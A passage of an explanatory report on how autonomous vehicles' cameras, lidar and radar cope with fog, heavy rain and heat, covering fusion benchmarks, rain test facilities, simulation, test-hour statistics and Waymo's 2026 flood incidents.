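The benefit is clearest when the scores are grouped by how much of the camera's view was blocked. In partly blocked images, adding a camera without RAF lowered the score from 0.784 to 0.781, while adding one with RAF raised it to 0.821. In completely blocked images, adding a camera without RAF lowered the score from 0.590 to 0.556. With RAF, the score stayed at 0.590, which is the most one could expect because a completely blocked camera provides no useful information.

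The labels in step 1 seem essential. When Park and colleagues let the network learn the reliability values only from its success at finding cars, the overall score was 0.764, lower than with no reliability estimate.

The gain in rain is less certain than the table suggests. On a stricter score that also compares box height, RAF reached 0.533 in rain, compared with 0.538 without a camera. RAF estimates only the camera's reliability, so it can't compensate for ice on the lidar.

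Adding the camera roughly doubles the calculation per scene and cuts the processing speed from 5.4 to 4.2 scenes per second. At the lower rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h moves 4 m between results. The extra calculation is a particular drawback in a hot climate, where the on-board computer may already be close to its temperature limit.

### What radar adds on real roads

*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on radar. Paek and Kong trained one network on every combination of K-Radar's sensors, so they could switch sensors off without retraining it. These are the network's scores for saloon cars. Paek and Kong count a detection at an overlap of 0.3, which is more lenient than the 0.5 in the previous table, but they compare boxes in three dimensions.

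| Weather | Radar | Lidar | Lidar and radar | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.407 | 0.730 | 0.777 | 0.788 |
| Fog | 0.844 | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| Rain | 0.410 | 0.643 | 0.710 | 0.729 |
| Sleet | 0.459 | 0.649 | 0.744 | 0.742 |
| Heavy snow | 0.565 | 0.545 | 0.654 | 0.658 |

Adding radar to lidar improved results in every kind of weather. The gain was 0.047 on clear days and 0.067 in rain, so only about 0.02 of the gain in rain may have been due to the rain itself. The gain was much larger in sleet and heavy snow, which froze onto or piled up on the lidar's cover. Paek and colleagues observed that raindrops slid off it.

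The fog result is relevant to highland mist because four of K-Radar's six fog recordings come from mountain roads. But lidar alone scored far higher in fog than on clear days, which the fog can't explain. The mountain scenes were probably easier, with less traffic, and the fog may have been thin. K-Radar defines fog only as weather in which distant objects are "dimly visible", and gives no visibility in metres or rainfall in mm/h. All six fog recordings were made in daylight.

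The choice of network also affects the result. In 2022, Paek and colleagues reported that radar outscored lidar in fog, 0.762 to 0.520, when boxes were compared from above. In 2025, with a different lidar network and a later version of the benchmark, lidar scored slightly higher than radar on the same measure, 0.936 to 0.920.

Every combination of sensors did poorly on buses and trucks in rain, with none scoring above 0.09. The paper doesn't explain why, and the test may have included very few of these vehicles. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) cautions that many evaluations use the same types of weather for training and testing, so they reveal little about how a system performs in weather that is new to it.

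### What a simulated radar can show

Panwar and colleagues found a smaller benefit on FogDrive, the simulated dataset with three densities of fog, when they added a forward-facing radar to a detector that already used cameras and lidar.

| Visibility | Cameras and lidar | Plus radar | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.768 | 0.778 | 0.010 |
| 100 m | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.013 |
| 50 m | 0.655 | 0.663 | 0.008 |

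The gain from adding radar was smallest in the thickest fog. It should have grown as the fog thickened if radar were making up for what fog hides from the other sensors. Panwar and colleagues conclude that the radar provided useful extra information in general, but nothing specific to fog. Some of the gain may not come from the radar, because the version with radar was trained for 13 more rounds.

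The experiment may also understate how much radar helps. The simulated radar covered an area containing only 43% of the labelled vehicles. The simulator also did not calculate how strongly each object reflects radio waves, which real radar systems use to separate vehicles from clutter.

Neither result shows whether fog degrades radar, because Panwar and colleagues left the radar data unchanged at every fog density. Assuming that radar is unaffected is reasonable for fog but much less so for rain.

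### Vehicles that share what they detect

In cooperative perception, nearby vehicles exchange sensor data by radio. A car entering a bank of mist could receive the position of a stopped lorry from a car that has already passed it. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) tested cooperative perception in simulation with up to five vehicles within 70 m of one another. They trained their systems only in clear weather, then added fog and rain.

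In light traffic, the score of a lidar-only cooperative system fell from 0.695 in clear weather to 0.360 in fog. With radar added, it fell only from 0.725 to 0.631. Radar therefore raised the score in fog by 0.27, more than 30 times the gain in FogDrive's thickest fog. Training probably explains much of the difference. FogDrive's detector was trained on foggy data, while the cooperative system was not, so radar may have compensated for the lack of training as well as for the laser light lost in fog.

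The cooperative study also simulates no loss of radar performance, even in rain of 40 mm/h. Yazgan and colleagues call the effect of rain on radar negligible, but Cowan and Stowe found that radar lost roughly 20% of its range in rain of about that intensity. One camera and radar system scored 0.648 in clear weather and 0.651 in fog, as expected, because the simulated fog could not affect the radar.

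The study compares different sensors but never compares a group of vehicles with a single one, so its results don't show how much sharing between vehicles helps. The system that was best without delay lost its lead when messages arrived 200 milliseconds late. At 60 km/h, a car moves 3.3 m in that time, so late messages give the wrong position for it.

Yazgan and colleagues also tested their radar software on real recordings from a single truck. Simply adding radar to lidar lowered the score for cars in fog from 0.258 to 0.245. The score rose to 0.338 when the software also used the radar's speed measurements to emphasise moving objects and to combine echoes from several moments. In clear or overcast weather, the same additions raised the score from 0.177 to 0.212. Scores were higher in fog because all the foggy scenes were on motorways, with fewer obstructions. Emphasising movement could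 be a disadvantage on hill roads, where the most dangerous object may be a stationary lorry.

### Gated and thermal cameras

A gated near-infrared camera can add detail that radar lacks, because its images exclude most of the light that nearby droplets scatter back. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) describes a test car with a gated camera, a thermal camera, two ordinary cameras, radar and two lidars. Bijelic and colleagues say the main constraint on gated cameras is eye safety, which limits the power of the laser flash.

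*Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a network that combines gated camera, ordinary camera, lidar and radar data, and weights them by entropy. Entropy measures how varied the values in part of an image are:

H = −Σ p·log₂(p)

where p is the share of pixels at each brightness level. A patch of uniform grey mist has an entropy of 0, and a patch in which all 256 levels are equally common has an entropy of 8. The network gives more weight to sensors with higher entropy. This suits fog, which makes images uniform. It may work less well in a monsoon, because reflections and water streaming down the glass also produce varied pixels, without showing what is on the road.

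Thermal cameras can miss objects that are as warm as the road, but measuring polarisation might help them detect vehicles. Sheeny (2020), in *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing*, trained networks to detect vehicles with a thermal camera that had four polarising filters at different angles. Smooth metal and glass tend to emit more strongly polarised radiation than rough surfaces do, so a vehicle could stand out even at the same temperature as its background. Polarisation would probably help less with detecting people's skin and clothing.

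Cost has slowed the adoption of thermal cameras. Phil Magney of the testing company VSI Labs called them "a nice-to-have, not a must-have" in the trade magazine feature *Seeing in the rain* (Grant, 2022). He expected pedestrian tests in low light to increase demand and lower the price.

### Keeping water off the sensors

Keeping a sensor's cover clean may matter more than adding another sensor, since water on the glass appears to harm cameras more than rain in the air does. The driver's wipers also clear the glass in front of cameras mounted behind the windscreen. But Grant reports that lidars and thermal cameras don't work behind UV-protected windscreens, so they need their own cleaning equipment. Paek and colleagues found that heavy snow covered the front of their sensors after five minutes of driving, and they suggest wipers for lidars.

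Wipers have to work fast in a cloudburst. By the figures given earlier, a forward-facing surface moving at 75 km/h receives rain at four times its natural intensity. In rain of 100 mm/h, this adds about 0.1 mm of water every second if none runs off, so a film can form between strokes even if the wiper passes once a second. A radar cover behind the grille usually has no wiper.

Air jets can blow drops away without blocking the view. This fits the wind-tunnel finding that a lidar's signal recovered sooner in stronger wind. The jets need a pump or compressor, and they may not clear water fast enough when it flows continuously.

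Heaters are better suited to mist than to monsoon rain. A small heater can prevent the condensation that forms when a cover is cooler than the dew point, for instance when a car leaves a cool garage on a humid morning. Drying off heavy rain takes far more power. According to Pao and colleagues, a forward-facing surface at 50 km/h receives 1.4 times the natural rain intensity, much less than at 75 km/h. In rain of 100 mm/h, a cover 10 cm square would still collect about 1.4 litres of water an hour. Evaporating it would take more than 900 W, about 100 times what a small lidar uses.

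Water-repellent coatings make water bead and roll off easily at speed. In slow traffic, the beads may stay in place and blur a camera's view. For radar, separate beads are probably less harmful than a continuous film. Coatings wear off, so a test on a new car is a poor guide to how the same car will perform two monsoons later.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, sent test vehicles to Seattle partly to try out hardware that removes water and dirt from sensors, according to Grant. Zoox also uses wind tunnels and airflow simulations to predict where water will collect. The article gives no figures for how well the hardware works.

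### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla, the best-known advocate of relying on cameras, began leaving radar out of its cars in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that when radar and cameras disagree, the software has to choose between them, and that cameras are more precise. In 2025 he called this problem "sensor contention" and said it makes cars less safe. Supporters also point out that people drive using their eyes.

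The worry about conflicting sensors is partly justified. BEVFusion failed completely without lidar, even though its cameras still worked, and plain radar fusion made the truck's detector slightly worse. But better fusion software solved much of the problem in both cases, and RAF kept nearly all the benefit of a clear camera while avoiding the harm from a blocked one.

Companies that use several sensors argue the opposite. "Sensor redundancy is key," says Mark Sandoval of the lidar maker Ouster in Grant's article, because each type has its own weaknesses. Ryan McMichael of Zoox, whose cars combine cameras, lidar, radar and thermal imaging, agrees. Sandoval goes too far, though, when he says that "water doesn't obscure the lidar signal", even with droplets on the sensor. Ouster made the lidars used for K-Radar, and their scores were lower in rain than on clear days, though differences between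 the scenes may explain part of this.

Grant also gives results at higher speeds from the AAA's simulated rain test, in which engineers sprayed the windscreen in front of the cameras. The cars hit a stationary target in 33% of runs at 56 km/h, and lane keeping failed in 69% of runs at 72 km/h. None of the cars warned that its performance had suffered. Grant doesn't say which cars also had radar, so we can't tell from these results whether radar would have prevented the collisions.

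K-Radar isn't a fair test of the camera-only approach. Its camera detector scored 0.149 on clear days, and Paek and Kong acknowledge that the camera network limits their system. A company with eight good cameras and millions of hours of video should do far better in clear weather, but the video can't restore contrast that mist has removed.

A camera-only car could drive safely in mist by slowing down. According to the earlier table, a car that detects unlit objects only 25 m ahead can stop in time from 44 km/h on a level road. A radar that reliably detected the same objects at 100 m would allow about 95 km/h, though few people would want to travel that fast in mist. A company can use radar's extra range to increase the safety margin or to let its cars drive faster, and it gains little safety if it always chooses speed.

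In monsoon rain, using several sensors together may not be enough. Valentina Donzella of the University of Warwick, who studies lidar in rain, says in Grant's article that sensors can't properly support a driver in heavy rain, "even combining the different sensor technologies". She recommends combining whatever data partly blocked sensors still provide and driving more slowly.

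## Can rain, fog and heat be reproduced for testing?

Test facilities can reproduce fog fairly well and rain less well. Artificial rain often differs from its stated intensity, and many of its drops are smaller and slower than natural ones. The most detailed comparison with natural rain stops at 20 mm/h, far below a monsoon burst. Heated chambers test a car's electronics well but can't reproduce the view over a hot road.

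### Road, track or simulator?

A company can test a driving system on public roads, in a simulator or at a closed facility. Public roads have real weather and traffic, but testers cannot schedule a cloudburst or repeat the same one after a software update. A simulator can run the same junction repeatedly in any weather, but the results depend on how well its programmers modelled the rain, the glass and the sensors. At a closed facility, staff can test real sensors in rain that they switch on and repeat, but only over a short stretch of road with little or no traffic.

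*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, a June 2026 study from Tongji University in Shanghai, notes that the UN's assessment method for automated driving combines facility tests, simulation and road driving. A facility is the best place to find the intensity of rain or fog at which a camera stops detecting a pedestrian 30 m away. A simulator can then predict what the car would do in thousands of variations of that scenario, and road driving can show whether those predictions were right.

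### Where it rains on demand

Singapore's test centre for autonomous vehicles, CETRAN, opened in November 2017. Its equipment included a rain simulator with adjustable intensity and a partly submerged area for flood tests (Smart Nation Singapore, 2017). Motor Authority reported in 2019 that a metal frame high above the road could pour 9 inches (about 230 mm) of rain an hour. That is well above the wettest hour in the Indian station records, although natural rain can be as intense for a few minutes.

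CETRAN is still in use, but the rain simulator's present role is unclear. According to *Autonomous Vehicles*, a guide from Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA), every autonomous vehicle must pass safety assessments at the centre before it can operate on public roads. The assessments begin with a closed-circuit test of basic manoeuvres. Loi (2025), in *How self-driving vehicles are tested before hitting the road*, describes one such test, in which the obstacles included a person on a zebra crossing and a jaywalking dummy. LTA lists no rain test among the steps. An operator must also pass an assessment on its actual route over a set period, which in Singapore will usually include some rain, though nobody controls the amount.

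PAVIN, the French chamber where much of the fog evidence was collected, can also produce rain. *Test Sites*, from the European research project ROADVIEW on automated driving in bad weather, gives the chamber's range as 10 to 180 mm/h for rain and 10 to 1,000 m for visibility in fog. It describes 120 mm/h as the peak of a severe European thunderstorm. The chamber is only 30 m long, so the project could place targets no farther than 28 m from the sensors.

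The CARISSMA centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, has two rain systems. Outdoors, 20 sprinklers water part of a 210 m track. Indoors, pipes and nozzles cover about 200 m² with up to 104 mm/h of rain, in drops as large as 7 mm, according to *Rain system*, a page from THI, the university that runs the centre. The university rents out the hall. The hall's rain area is 50 m long, so a car at 60 km/h crosses it in 3 seconds.

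The Tongji study lists rain settings of 30, 50 and 80 mm/h for Jtown, a Japanese facility that can also produce fog and artificial sunlight. *The Rain Test Domain* (2025) describes Digitrans, an outdoor plant in Austria that can wet 600 m² of road. CENS (2025) reports that in October 2025 Taiwan opened a test site that can produce dense fog and heavy rain.

### Less rain than the label

A test facility's stated rain intensity is often a setting rather than a measurement of the rain that falls. At PAVIN, operators calculate it by dividing the water flow metered at the pump by the area the rain covers. That calculation includes water that may drift away as mist or run down the walls.

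The ROADVIEW project measured what reached the sensors' surroundings at two sites. The Tongji study reports the averages:

| Site | Nominal (mm/h) | Measured (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoors | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA, outdoors | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA, outdoors | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
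| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

Errors of this size affect how to interpret sensor tests. By the rain formula given earlier, extinction grows with intensity to the power of 0.63, so rain at 50 mm/h should weaken light about 35% more per metre than rain at 31.2 mm/h. A researcher who measured a lidar's loss under the sprinklers and attributed it to 50 mm/h would overestimate how well the lidar works in rain.

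The choice of instrument may explain part of the difference. Raisuddin and colleagues, who used recordings from the same outdoor track, say that the average intensities match the nominal ones. ROADVIEW's *Rain Validation* describes measuring the rain with a disdrometer, a small weather station, and containers that collect water for half an hour. It warns that the disdrometer's intensity reading is unsuitable for artificial rain, so the team calculated the volume of water from the drop sizes.

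The equipment also limits how much road can be covered with heavy rain outdoors. ROADVIEW tested two garden sprinklers, which delivered 6.9 and 8.9 litres a minute over a half-circle with a radius of 9 m. Spread evenly, that is only 3 to 4 mm/h, so reaching 50 mm/h takes a dozen or more sprinklers with overlapping areas. Twenty sprinklers supply enough water for about 160 to 210 m² at that intensity, which is consistent with the 28 m stretch that CARISSMA achieved.

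### Drops that are too small and too slow

Even at the correct intensity, artificial rain can affect a sensor differently from natural rain. The Tongji team examined this in a single-lane facility, which they don't name, with nozzles overhead. At the weakest setting, "drizzle", they took measurements under one group of three nozzles, at 45 points in five rows of nine, over an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long. At each point, a disdrometer sorted the drops by size and speed into a 32-by-32 grid.

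For comparison, the researchers ran a disdrometer outdoors in Zhengzhou, in central China, for a year and collected more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain. In natural rain, larger drops fall faster. Some of the artificial rain followed this pattern, but much of it consisted of small, slow drops whose speed had little to do with their size. The team suggests that these drops form because the nozzles atomise the water or because larger drops break up.

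Low ceilings could add to the problem. A natural raindrop 3 mm across falls at about 8 m/s. Starting from rest at PAVIN's 2.2 m ceiling, the same drop would reach only about 4.4 m/s by 1 m above the floor, roughly the height of a car's sensors. At the same rainfall intensity, the air would therefore hold nearly twice as many drops, which would block nearly twice as much light. Nozzles push the water out under pressure, so the actual difference may be smaller.

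The team scored each point's realism by comparing its grid with the average grid for natural rain of about the same intensity. The score is

realism = S^ξ·φ

where S is the structural similarity of the two grids, the measure used earlier to compare images, and ξ sets how strongly it counts. The factor φ is a penalty that lowers the score when the artificial rain contains drops of a size and speed absent from natural rain, or far too many or too few of a particular kind.

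A moving car passes through many points, so the team then calculated an equivalent intensity for each path along the lane, giving more weight to points with higher realism. Suppose a path has two points, one with 10 mm/h and a realism of 0.6, the other with 16 mm/h and a realism of 0.2. The equivalent intensity is (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 16)/0.8 = 11.5 mm/h, compared with a plain average of 13 mm/h.

| Path, from one side of the lane to the other | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent intensity (mm/h) | Realism |
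|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 1.0 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.6 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 0.43 |
| VI (between IV and V) | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 0.46 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.69 |

A car that drifted about a metre sideways, from the wetter of paths III and V to the drier, would receive less than half as much rain. On a setting called "drizzle", every path received more than 4 mm/h, the British threshold for heavy steady rain.

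Finally, the team compared lidar readings in the artificial rain with those in RainSense, their collection of 728 recordings from natural rain with dummies 20 and 40 m from the sensors. For the artificial rain, they used the same model of lidar and placed the same kind of dummy 20 m away. On paths II and III, near the middle of the spray, the readings were at or below the bottom of the range for natural rain of the same intensity. Small, slow drops would have this effect. On paths I and V, the lidar recorded too many points on the dummy. The team recommends paths IV and VI, where readings were closest to those in natural rain.

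The study covers one setting and one group of nozzles, and the readings for path VI are interpolated from the neighbouring paths. The ± figures in the table depend partly on the lidar comparison, so that comparison can't independently prove that the method picks the right paths. But two test cars in the same lane, on the same setting, can receive very different rain, and this basic finding doesn't depend on the scoring.

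### Why a lidar recovered at 120 mm/h

Differences in the raindrops probably also explain a strange result from PAVIN. *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars* (Montalban, Reymann and colleagues, 2021) tested five lidars at nine rain intensities from 20 to 120 mm/h. The number of points on the targets fell as the rain got heavier, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h.

Heavier natural rain is unlikely to improve a lidar's view. Montalban and colleagues attribute the recovery to the chamber's nozzles. The chamber uses different combinations of nozzles for different intensities, which changes the size of the drops and where they fall. Suppose the drops were 1 mm across at 90 mm/h and 1.5 mm across at 120 mm/h. The larger drops fall about a third faster, and each gram of water in them blocks a third less light. Together these effects outweigh the extra water, so the rain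 would block about a third less light at 120 mm/h than at 90 mm/h. These sizes are hypothetical, but the example shows that a small change in the drops can make heavier rain block less light.

Facilities could avoid such confusion by publishing drop sizes and speeds along with intensity. No common specification exists yet, though an ISO working group is developing test methods for sensors in bad weather.

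Fog is easier to reproduce because its droplets are so light that they reach their natural falling speed almost at once, even under a low ceiling. An instrument can also measure visibility directly, so an error in the water flow matters less. But a 30 m chamber can't reproduce driving at speed from clear air into a bank of mist.

### No reference for monsoon rain

The Zhengzhou samples and RainSense both stop at 20 mm/h, so a facility that produces 80 or 230 mm/h can't use them to check whether its drops resemble those of a monsoon burst. The Zhengzhou samples also cover only one year in one place. In July 2021, Zhengzhou received 201.9 mm of rain in a single hour, about ten times the samples' upper limit. ROADVIEW's comparison used an even shorter record, with 370 rainy minutes in five days.

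This gap would be easy to fill. Monsoon rain falls in Kochi for the equivalent of 24 full days, so a disdrometer there could record about 35,000 rainy minutes in one season, more than three times as many as in the Zhengzhou library. These would probably include many of the most intense bursts.

Road tests in the tropics may leave out rain. ASEAN NCAP's *Test Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance* (2026), from South-East Asia's car safety rating programme, sets out a 79.5 km motorway route and a 32.9 km urban route in Malaysia. It requires favourable weather and rules out heavy rain. This makes the comparison between cars fairer, but buyers cannot tell from the result how the system copes with an ordinary Malaysian cloudburst.

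### Weather in a simulator

A simulator can produce weather of any intensity, but its settings may not correspond to physical measurements. In CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, the standard rain setting is a scale from 0 to 100 rather than a rate in mm/h, and it changes only what the cameras record. Researchers have to add the effects on lidar and radar themselves, and some simulation studies, such as the earlier one on cooperative driving, leave radar unaffected.

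Simulated rain can also be too easy to detect. Raisuddin and colleagues used a network to find and delete rain points. It found 99.99% of the simulated points at every intensity, but 96% to 99% of those from sprinklers, so it missed sprinkler points at least 100 times as often.

The best way to check a rain simulation is to run the same test physically and in the simulator. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a method from Graz University of Technology in which engineers drive through rain from the plant at Digitrans, recreate the drive in a simulator, and compare the real and simulated sensor data statistically. A good match supports using the simulator for similar rain and sensors, but not for rain far more intense than the plant produced.

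### Damaging the data on purpose

In fault injection, a tester alters a sensor's data, instead of making rain, to check whether software detects that the sensor has gone wrong. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, released a free toolkit for this in November. It has 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four levels of severity. They cover hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, and combinations of these.

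The toolkit inserts faults in bursts and labels every affected image or scan, so a tester knows when each fault began. Suppose a camera records 30 images a second, a simulated film of water appears at image 300, and the software reports a blocked view at image 345. A car at 60 km/h would travel 25 m during that 1.5-second delay. The delay would be hard to measure in natural rain because no one could say at which image the view became too poor.

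The severity levels don't correspond to rain in mm/h, though, and Possenti and colleagues show examples of altered data without testing any detector on them. Recorded data is also fixed, so if the software brakes, the next image still comes from the original drive. Older tools such as AVFI and CarFASE avoid this by injecting faults inside the CARLA simulator, where a late detection can lead to a crash.

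The method also suits heat. Possenti and colleagues cite studies in which temperature shifted the calibration of lidar and radar. A tester could add such a shift to recorded data. The tester could also delay images by the lag measured on a hot chip, which would show how thermal throttling affects the whole system without heating it.

### Ovens for cars

Heat is the easiest of the three conditions to reproduce for electronics. A climate chamber can hold the air at 50 °C for days, and engineers can repeat the test after every change to the software. The result is useful only if the computer runs its full driving workload.

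Sunlight and airflow are harder to reproduce. A chamber without sun lamps leaves out half the heat load on the small lidar described earlier. The fans that keep a chamber's temperature even may also cool a computer better than the still air in a parked car's boot. Waymo's wind tunnel and desert drives addressed different parts of this problem.

For thermal cameras, the chamber has to reproduce the scene as well as the temperature. A tester could recreate thermal crossover by placing a dummy heated to 34 °C in front of a panel at the same temperature, then warming the panel in small steps to find the temperatures at which detection fails and returns. PAVIN already has reference plates that emit a known amount of thermal radiation, which would help calibrate the test.

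The Gulf may get a dedicated testing facility. Gulf News' *First smart and autonomous mobility testing centre to open in Abu Dhabi* says feasibility studies and design work for the centre should finish by the end of 2026.

### How many hours on the road?

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars fail in fewer than 1% of the hours they spend in a downpour. "Fail" could mean a collision or an emergency takeover by a safety driver. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, the company needs

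0.99^n ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 299 hours in downpours without a single failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 470.

The Indian rainfall study cited at the start counted about 200 events a year at 126 stations with more than 50 mm in two hours. That is 1.6 events, or 3.2 hours, per station per year. A car that drives at random times therefore spends about one hour in 2,760 in such rain. To collect 299 of them, the company has to drive

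299 × 2,760 ≈ 825,000 hours

A taxi running ten hours a day would take 226 years. If all the events fell between June and September, driving only in those months would cut the total to about 275,000 hours. A company in Mumbai would need fewer hours than one in Delhi.

Small trials fall far short of these figures. Singapore's 30 autonomous vehicles covered 189,300 km in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S’pore roads* (2026). At an average of 20 km/h, that is about 9,500 hours. At the Indian rate, 3.4 of those hours would have been in downpours. Even if such rain were five times as common in Singapore, the fleet would need 13 years to reach 299 hours.

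The Business Times' *Grab gets approval to test its autonomous vehicle services with the public* reports that the shuttles had driven more than 10,000 km before Singapore allowed the public on board in January. At the same speed and the Indian rate, this distance would include about 11 minutes of downpour. Operating hours can reduce the exposure further. The shuttles were to run from 9.30 am to 5 pm, so they would probably miss many of the late-afternoon and evening storms.

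The calculation also treats every hour as independent, which overstates the evidence. Thirty cars driving for an hour in the same storm encounter much the same rain, so their 30 hours provide less evidence than 30 hours in separate storms. A closed facility could complete 299 ten-minute runs in 50 hours, but all of them would be on the same short stretch of road under the same nozzles.

A fleet of 1,000 taxis running ten hours a day could cover 825,000 hours in under three months, or the lower total in about four weeks of the monsoon. But the company would already have 1,000 cars on the road by then, and it would collect the evidence only if it kept them driving through the storms.

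## How have driverless fleets fared in storms, fog and heat?

Floodwater has caused driverless fleets more visible trouble than falling rain. In 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove into flooded roads in Texas and Georgia and stalled on others in California. By November, Waymo was taking its cars off the road before storms arrived. This keeps passengers out of danger but leaves little evidence of how well the cars drive in a storm. For fog, the main public record is a US investigation into Tesla's driver assistance. Operators have published very little about monsoon rain or extreme heat.

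### The car in the creek

Waymo opened its San Antonio service in February 2026. In early April, floodwater stranded one of its empty cars there (Clayton, 2026, *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service*). On 20 April, another empty car drove onto a flooded road, and the current carried it into Salado Creek. The city's airport recorded 112 mm of rain that day, about as much as New Delhi received in its wettest hour on record. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day.

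Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Its sensors and perception software had therefore worked at least in part, and its decision to slow down instead of stopping led to the loss of the car.

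Waymo restricted its service the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered all 3,791 of its vehicles that could drive without a person. Waymo owns them all and could change their operating limits remotely, so none had to visit a garage. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high.

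These restrictions were only an interim remedy. NHTSA's 11 May letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), stated that the final remedy was still in development and required an amended report describing it. Some news outlets have reported that a software update fixed the problem, but neither document describes a change to how a car responds once it has detected deep water.

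### The storm that came before the warning

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that more than 50 mm of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May. Quartz (2026) reported that an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and stopped there for about an hour. Waymo said that only this car needed recovery and that the storm had briefly held up "a handful" of others.

Waymo already had its new flood precautions in place, but they depended partly on advance notice. According to the company's account in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's other triggers took effect. Clogged drains made the flooding worse. A rain forecast gives little warning of a blocked drain, so a car sometimes has to recognise a flood by itself.

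A passenger's experience suggests that the cars were poor at this. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, got stuck three times on what should have been a 20-minute ride:

- The car tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then got out without help.
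- Under a bridge, it picked the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through. An agent reversed it out again.

The car that drove in at normal speed may not have detected the water at all, though a passenger's account isn't enough to tell. That error differs from the one in San Antonio, where the car slowed down. The third error is perhaps the most surprising, because the traffic in the next lane showed which way was passable.

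Cars also made the opposite mistake. Traffic Technology Today reported that in early May, a Waymo stalled at water on a road in Austin while human drivers passed it in the adjacent lane. Making cars more cautious about water will probably cause more of these stops, and a stopped car can block an escape route in a flood.

AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin by late May. Some of these pauses followed floods, while those in Dallas and Houston were precautions ahead of forecast storms. Clayton expected service in San Antonio to resume in the week of 10 May, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) still described it as paused on 22 May.

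### San Francisco and Los Angeles

The same problem appeared even in San Francisco, Waymo's home ground. On 18 November, 58.7 mm of rain fell on the city centre, nearly the average for the whole of November. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not pause the service until about 11 am, when streets were already under water. The mayor said that at least five of its cars had stalled, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

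Several of the stalled cars got in the way of other people. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that one car stopped in one of the few usable lanes on Oak Street, where water was spouting from the manholes. Another sat at a flooded junction for half an hour with a passenger inside before remote staff moved it to the right-hand lane. Service resumed the next day.

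Five days later, at 4 am on 23 November, Waymo pre-emptively paused its whole Bay Area service after several days of talks with the city about forecast storms and unusually high tides. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* quotes the company as writing, "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." The latest forecasts that day were for less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, but the tides remained a concern, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*. On 1 December, Waymo also parked its cars in Los Angeles during a storm, reports Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026).

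Waymo had already paused service in San Francisco for a weather warning on 25 December 2025, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes. In 2026 the company acted earlier. A fleet in California can do this with little lost service because such storms are rare. Kochi receives as much rain in an average monsoon as central San Francisco would in 33 days like 18 November. Kochi's drains and roads differ, so it would not flood 33 times, but a company that parked its cars for every comparable forecast there would be out of service for much of the season.

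### Why is standing water hard to judge?

Floodwater can reflect the sky, trees or buildings, so that a camera records them where the road should be. Muddy water under a grey sky looks much like wet tarmac. A model that has learned to recognise floodwater by one of these appearances may miss the others.

The missing lidar returns described earlier are a useful clue to flooding, but a dark, wet road can cause them too. Lidar beams are also far apart at the distances where a car needs to start braking. If a lidar sits 1.8 m above a level road and its beams are 0.7 degrees apart, three neighbouring beams angled down by 3.2, 2.5 and 1.8 degrees reach the road at 32, 41 and 57 m. A flood covering the road from 45 to 55 m ahead lies entirely between two beams, so the lidar has no data on it. At 64 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 41 m to stop, so it has to start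 braking very soon after the first beam touches the water.

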